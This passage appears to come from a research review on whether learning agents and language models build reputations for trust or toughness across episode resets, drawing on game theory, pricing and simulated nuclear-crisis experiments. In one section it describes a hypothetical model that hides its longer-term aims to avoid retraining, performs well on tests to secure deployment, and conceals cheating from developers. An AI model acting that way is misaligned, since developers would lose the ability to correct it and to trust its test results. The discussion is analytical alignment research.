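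The Avalon agents sometimes made sacrifices to gain trust. An evil player that lets an early mission succeed helps the other side, but it may get picked for a later mission that it can sabotage. Evil players did this in 9 of 12 games when Ellawela set the model to medium or high reasoning effort. At low effort, they did it in none of the 6 games in the same batch and in 27 of 76 other games. The benefit came within the same game, so this is reputation-building within an episode. None of Ellawela's measures shows an agent accepting a worse result in one game so that others would trust it in the next.

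### Training over several attempts

A different line of research changes what training rewards. Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, on trials of up to three attempts at the same task. After a failed attempt, the program resets the task to its starting state, but the model keeps a transcript and writes a reflection on what went wrong. The training method, LaMer, credits an action in the first attempt with

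remaining reward in this attempt + 0.6 × return of the second attempt + 0.36 × return of the third.

The discount factor between episodes is therefore 0.6, where ordinary training would have 0. The table compares LaMer with the strongest ordinary method that Jiang and colleagues tested:

| Task | Success on the first attempt: ordinary | First attempt: LaMer | Success within three attempts: ordinary | Within three: LaMer |
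|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) | 42% | 42% | 44% | 56% |
| Minesweeper | 52% | 44% | 55% | 74% |
| Webshop (simulated online shopping) | 73% | 68% | 75% | 89% |

In Minesweeper and Webshop, the model did worse on the first attempt but better overall, apparently because it used the first attempt to gather information. Building a reputation can also involve accepting an early loss for a later gain, but here the gain comes from what the agent has learned about the task, and there are no partners who could learn about the agent. The results show that training can reward a language model for accepting early losses, but they do not show how such training affects its behavior toward others.

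Garcia Segura and colleagues tested this with a partner that was also learning. They used two copies of gemma-2-2b, another small model, and changed the weights of both. One copy, the shaper, maximised its total reward over five episodes of 20 rounds, and its prompt included a count of earlier outcomes. The other was a naive learner that updated its weights after every episode. The table gives average rewards per round:

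| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Its partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

Longer-term training made the shaper better at influencing its partner, but whether the partner benefited depended on the game. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner earned far less than the payoff of 1 it could have guaranteed by always defecting. The pair learned to cooperate only after the researchers changed the shaper's payoffs so that it earned the most from mutual cooperation.

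In a control experiment, one of two naive learners received a summary of the current episode but still did not shape its partner. Because the summary left out earlier episodes, the control doesn't separate the effect of remembering those episodes from the effect of a reward that spans them.

The partner in these experiments had no record to consult and no contact with third parties, so the shaper built no reputation beyond this one relationship. A more direct test would train language models on the donation game with gossip. One group would maximise reward within each episode and the other across several episodes, and each group would be tested both with gossip kept between episodes and with it deleted. If training had taught the models to build reputations across resets, the group maximising reward across episodes should help more near the end of an episode than the other group, but only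 when the gossip was kept.

### Reward within the episode or beyond it

Even if ordinary training doesn't give a model goals that extend to later episodes, it may not remove such goals from a model that already has them. A reward seeker is a hypothetical model that pursues reward for its own sake. An on-episode reward seeker pursues reward only in the current episode, while a beyond-episode reward seeker also pursues it in later episodes or for other copies of itself. Only the beyond-episode seeker has a reason to protect a reputation that outlasts the episode.

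Training could leave a model with motives that extend beyond the current episode. Human writing often treats an AI system as a single individual with a name, and developers train their models to have a consistent character, so a model might come to treat all copies with the same weights as itself. If episodes never affect one another, caring about those copies would not change the model's behaviour in training, so training would not penalise it. A model that understood its training might also hide its longer-term aims to avoid having them trained away. It would then have a reason to build a reputation with its developers by doing well in their tests, because failing could prevent its deployment.

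The case for on-episode motives is strongest when episodes affect one another. Suppose a model earns reward in one episode for completing a task and in a separate episode for honestly reporting whether it cheated. A model that seeks reward beyond the current episode might conceal the cheating so that developers don't close the loophole. It would then lose the reward for honesty, and training would push it to care less about other episodes. The same would happen if several copies worked on one software project, each rewarded only for its own part, and one neglected its part to help the others. Planning for later episodes also uses reasoning that could have gone into the current task. Because on-episode and beyond-episode seekers both pursue reward, a fairly small change to the weights might turn one into the other.

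These arguments are largely compatible. A reset stops training from rewarding concern for later episodes, but training penalises that concern only when it lowers reward in the current episode. Maths problems and coding puzzles rarely give a model the chance to sacrifice reward for its reputation, so a habit of protecting its reputation, learned from human text, could persist through a lot of training on them. Training with many partners would provide more such chances, so it would be more likely to remove the habit if it scored each episode separately.

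So far, this debate rests mostly on argument rather than evidence. Tewolde and colleagues cite research in which models with stronger reasoning cooperate less, as one would expect if training on separate episodes discouraged sacrifice. But the reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested cooperated when gossip made cooperation worthwhile. Reasoning models may have become less generous to strangers without losing the ability to build a reputation.

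### Resets in training, memory in deployment

A deployed agent may keep notes on its customers, use the same account for years and deal with partners who read its reviews. If its training included none of this, its behaviour could go wrong in two ways. It might treat every customer as someone it will never meet again and so fail to build a reputation that would benefit its owner, for example in the markets for AI services that Gatta and colleagues model. Or it might start protecting its reputation as soon as it had a memory and a lasting name, although no reward in training had depended on reputation.

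A developer who tests a model only with its memory cleared would miss problems that appear only when it has memory. In Zhu and colleagues' experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 in reasoning mode went from never helping to always helping when gossip was added, with no further training. Testing the same weights with and without memory, and with fixed and changing names, would reveal such differences before deployment.

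An account's reputation may also not match the model running the account. If a developer replaces the model, the account may keep its old reviews, as store 7 could keep its reputation in population-based training. One model may also run thousands of accounts, and customers who know this can learn about the model from all of them. But accounts that share the same weights can behave differently if their prompts or memories differ, so a review of one is only partial evidence about another.

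## Whether the same conditions produce reputations for toughness

An agent can invest in its reputation by helping strangers or by starting price wars. The investment condition does not include the act's effect on the other side, so a training setup that meets it for helpful acts may also meet it for hostile ones. The details of the game then determine which kind agents learn.

### What favours one over the other

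A reputation for toughness helps agents that gain from being left alone, as the chain store does, because a record of hostility drives others away. It does not help Mailath and Samuelson's firm, which needs customers to trust it, or an agent in a donation game, which gets nothing unless another agent helps it.

The other agents must also have a better alternative than a fight. With Selten's payoffs, an entrant stays out if it thinks the chance of a price war is above 50%. If staying out were worth only 0.2 instead of 1, the chance would have to be above 90%, and the store would need a far more consistent record of fighting entrants.

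That record has to show when the store fights as well as how often. A store that attacked everyone, including those that stayed out, would give nobody a reason to stay out. The labels in most experiments on cooperation don't include these circumstances. Scoring, for example, gives a bad label to any agent that refuses to help, whether it was answering a challenge or exploiting a stranger.

Other sources of information can make fighting less worthwhile. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) adds public signals about the store's true type to the chain-store game, which arrive in every period whatever the store does. A long enough horizon eventually leads to full deterrence in the 1982 models, but with these signals it may not, even if the store is very patient, because an ordinary store's reputation tends to decline as evidence about its type comes in. Deterrence is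 still stronger in early periods, when a weaker reputation is enough to keep entrants out. Learning agents might face a similar problem if their partners could also watch them in other games.

### When both sides invest

Selten's entrants each play once, so they have no reputation of their own to protect. Suppose instead that two long-lived agents fight over a market, and each loses 2 per round until one gives in. The other then gains 3 in every later encounter, for a discounted total of W = 3γ/(1−γ). Game theorists call this a war of attrition.

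Let h be the chance that an agent gives in during a given round. Giving in brings nothing more, while holding out for one more round brings h·W − (1−h)·2 on average. In an equilibrium where both sides sometimes do each, the two options must be equally good, so

h = 2/(W + 2).

With γ = 0.5, each side gives in with probability 0.4 per round. They fight about 0.6 rounds on average, compared with 6.5 rounds at γ = 0.9 and 74 at γ = 0.99. Patience makes winning more valuable, so both sides hold out longer, and on average their losses from fighting cancel the whole gain.

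The same game also has equilibria without fighting, in which one side always gives in at once and the other never does. Agents in a population can settle into one of these equilibria if they recognise one another.

### Pecking orders without investment

Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, observed this in populations of six agents playing the game Chicken. An agent that plays "hawk" against a "dove" gets 5 and the dove gets −2. Two doves get 0 each, and two hawks get −10 each. Every episode was a single round against a random opponent, and each agent saw only that opponent's identity number.

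In most pairs, one agent came to play hawk and the other dove. The 300 populations settled into 248 different hierarchies, so an agent's rank seems to have depended largely on chance. When the researchers replaced some of the identity numbers with random ones, the hierarchies became weaker.

A dominant agent didn't need to invest in a reputation for toughness, even though it seems to have one. Its return covered a single round, so the discount factor of 0.99 had no effect. Hawk is the better choice against an opponent that plays dove more than 8/13 (about 62%) of the time. If one agent happens to play hawk more often early in training, its opponent learns to yield, which makes playing hawk even more rewarding.

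Rachum and colleagues describe dominant agents as enforcing the hierarchy, because a subordinate that plays hawk usually gets −10. But the dominant agent also gets −10, when it could have yielded and got −2. If the subordinate kept playing hawk, the dominant agent would learn to yield through its updates.

In another experiment, two trained agents joined four untrained ones, which took the identity numbers of the agents they replaced. The newcomers reproduced the old rankings among themselves with a median accuracy of 80%, compared with 50% by chance. The trained agents probably kept treating each number as they had treated its previous owner. If so, the newcomers inherited their predecessors' reputations, much like a policy copied into an existing slot in population-based training.

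A cross-episode objective can determine which side yields. In the version of chicken that Garcia Segura and colleagues used, pairs of naive language-model learners settled into one of two unequal outcomes, and the winner varied from run to run. The shaper was rewarded during training for making its partner yield in later episodes, and it got the higher payoff.

Persistence can also influence a partner for reasons unrelated to toughness. In *Stubborn* (Rachum, Nakar and Mirsky, 2023), two agents had to agree on one of two prizes, and each was more likely to give way the longer the other insisted. But they shared every reward equally and had different information about the prizes, so insisting on a prize could be a sign that it was good.

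### Learning to deter a price-cutter

Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested more directly whether agents learn costly deterrence. They trained small language models to set prices against one rival in 16-period episodes. The rival was a script that cut its price to 10–25% below the monopoly price in about half the periods. The agent could stop these cuts for ten periods by starting a price war, which meant pricing at least 0.1 below both the competitive price and the rival's price.

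With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, ten periods of peace are worth about as much as 5.9 undiscounted periods. Tran and Yu calculate that a war early in an episode would earn the agent more than matching the rival's cut, by about one period's competitive profit. The rival always responded to a war, so q was 1. The table counts a run as having learned to answer cuts with war if the agent did so in at least 10% of its replies.

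| Training | Runs | Runs that learned the price war |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, without help | 9 | 0 |
| Language model, 10% of its replies replaced by a war | 4 | 4 |
| Language model, 3% replaced by a war | 2 | 2 |
| Language model, forced wars left out of its updates | 1 | 0 |
| Language model, random prices forced instead | 3 | 2 |
| Q-learning with a table | 50 | 49 |

The model also failed to learn to wage the war in 18 further unaided runs, which used other language models, another algorithm or other cheating rivals. The main obstacle was too little exploration. In each of the first nine runs, the model tried a war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies. Q-learners try every price, so they eventually found the war, but they needed 30 times as much experience as the language models had. With equal experience, only one Q-learner in 50 found it.

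The language models usually learned to match the rival's price cut instead of fighting a price war. Matching only required copying a price already in the prompt. When the researchers forced price wars during training, the models learned to fight them, but mostly in situations like those where the researchers had forced them.

Agents learned to be deterred more easily than they learned to be tough. Models trained with γ = 0.9 kept their prices high in all three runs against a rival that copied their last price, while models trained with γ = 0 undercut it. But when two copies of a deterred agent played each other, neither punished a price cut. Entrants may therefore learn to avoid a tough store long before any store learns to be tough.

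The agents trained against the price-cutter also played copies of themselves. In four of the nine runs, each copy matched the other's cuts closely enough to make a 10% cut unprofitable. In two others, the copies undercut each other into a price war. As in the war of attrition, two agents that fight back can do worse together than two that don't.

These experiments concern deterrence within one relationship, since no other firm was watching. The same limitation applies to *Algorithmic Predation* (2025), in which reinforcement learners in a simulated market learned to drive competitors out with low prices. Their incentive was the monopoly profit available after competitors left, and it was zero when none would leave. A predator in such a market can profit even if no later entrant hears about its conduct. *Grounding Natural Language for Multi-agent Decision-Making with Multi-agentic LLMs* (2025)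 includes a war of attrition between language-model agents, but its non-repeated version has no later contest in which a reputation could help.

### Simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play 21 games as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. On each turn, each side announced an intention and chose an action, and the two could differ. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Each model received information about its opponent's announcements and actions from the last five turns, and about major deceptions from earlier turns.

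Nine games had no deadline apart from a general limit of 40 turns. In the other twelve, the scenario set a deadline of 12 to 20 turns. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played a copy of itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

GPT-5.2 changed most when games had a deadline. In a typical game without one, its most extreme action was to move nuclear weapons forward. In a typical game with a deadline, it threatened major cities or went further. In one game it showed restraint for 18 turns, then chose a campaign of nuclear strikes on the final turn, which a random accident built into the simulation escalated to all-out war.

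If the models had been fighting to build reputations, they should have fought most when many turns remained and least at a known end, but GPT-5.2 did the opposite. However, Payne acknowledges that the scenarios with deadlines also told different stories. The scenarios without deadlines described allies or other powers watching for weakness, while those with deadlines emphasised immediate stakes. In one of them, whoever held more territory on turn 15 won everything. GPT-5.2 also faced mostly Claude in games without a deadline and mostly Gemini in games with one.

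Escalation was not clearly a sacrifice either, because the side that took the more aggressive action usually gained territory on the same turn, although both sides lost forces. Threats of strategic nuclear attack had their full effect on territory only after one side had used a nuclear weapon. A show of toughness could therefore help a side under the scoring rules even if it didn't change what the opponent believed.

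The models mentioned reputation. Claude justified one escalation by writing that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve". But these rivals existed only in the scenario, which described other powers as watching. Written reasons also don't reliably predict behaviour. Some of the untrained pricing agents that Tran and Yu tested wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only GPT-5.2 retaliated.

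Opponents rarely backed down after displays of toughness. They de-escalated after 25% of the 268 nuclear-level actions, which ranged from signals to strikes, and after 18% of those at or above the level of a tactical strike. These figures suggest a low q, but they don't show what opponents would have done without the nuclear action. Copying the game just before that action and replacing it with a milder one would give a proper comparison.

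Two copies of Claude rated each other as highly credible, reached nuclear escalation on turn 4 and finished their game on turn 7. Payne calls this a "credibility trap", in which belief in each other's threats speeds up a conflict. But two copies of GPT-5.2, which also found each other credible, played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signals. Each pair played only one game, and the scenarios differed, so credibility may not explain the difference.

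### A proposed test with eight conditions

No experiment seems to have isolated a learned reputation for toughness, where an agent learns to fight at a loss because others will hear about it and keep away. The design below is a proposed way to isolate one.

Fifty stores train in trials of 20 episodes. Each episode has one town and one entrant and uses Selten's payoffs, so a store can't make up the loss from a fight before the reset. A store sees how many episodes remain and the record for its current name. The entrants follow a fixed rule. One in ten always comes in. The other nine stay out if they know that the store with this name fought the last time somebody entered. All come in if they know nothing.

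The eight conditions are the possible combinations of three settings. The program either keeps or clears the entrants' memory between episodes, either keeps or shuffles the stores' names, and trains each store on its reward from either one episode or the whole trial.

| Entrants' memory | Names | Reward counted over | Predicted response to entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Stable | Trial | Fight, except in the last episode | Later gains exceed the cost |
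| Kept | Stable | Episode | Share | Later gains don't count |
| Kept | Shuffled | Trial | Share | Other stores get most of the gains |
| Kept | Shuffled | Episode | Share | Gains go elsewhere and don't count |
| Cleared | Stable | Trial | Share | Entrants don't know of the fight |
| Cleared | Stable | Episode | Share | Entrants don't know, and gains don't count |
| Cleared | Shuffled | Trial | Share | Entrants don't know of the fight |
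| Cleared | Shuffled | Episode | Share | Entrants don't know, and gains don't count |

In the first condition, fighting costs 2 and raises the expected profit in the next episode by 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, so a single remaining episode makes it worthwhile. With shuffled names, a store has only a 1 in 50 chance of getting the same name back in each later episode. Even with 19 episodes left, fighting raises its expected later profit by at most 2.7 × 19/50, or about 1.0, which is less than fighting costs. With only ten stores, the later gain could reach 5.1, and a store might fight early in a trial despite the shuffling.

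A successful store rarely has to fight, so the experimenter should freeze the weights after training, copy the game at various points and force a rival to enter. Tran and Yu similarly forced price cuts in copies of their market. A store that fights to build a reputation should fight in early episodes and share the market in the last one. If it also fights in the last episode, it may have a habit of fighting or a motive such as spite or a dislike of unequal rewards (inequity aversion).

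Testing the role of observers requires a separate comparison. In a random half of the training episodes, the program would leave the result off the record and tell the store so before the store acted. A store that is building a reputation should fight only in early encounters that go on the record. If it fought just as often off the record, that would suggest some other cause.

The first version of the test should have no outer loop, because selection on profits over several episodes could favour fighting even in the single-episode conditions. A later version could add an outer loop and use context swapping as a control.

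Selection can also favour fighting that deters nobody, if stores and entrants compete to be copied. Suppose a fight lowers the store's score by 2 and the entrant's by 6, in a population of three. The average score of the other two agents then falls by 3, so the store gains relative to them. Keeping entrants out of the selection process avoids this.

Once the test works with fixed entrants, learning entrants could replace them. The program would then also have to restore the learning entrants' weights after each episode in the conditions without memory.

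A parallel version could test whether stores learn to build trust in the same setup. Stores would give up 2 to serve a visitor well, and each later visitor that knew of it would bring 3 more. Because good service has to continue, the experimenter should compare only how often stores learn to make the first sacrifice in each version. If stores learned to serve well but not to fight, one possible explanation to check is that they tried fighting less often during training.
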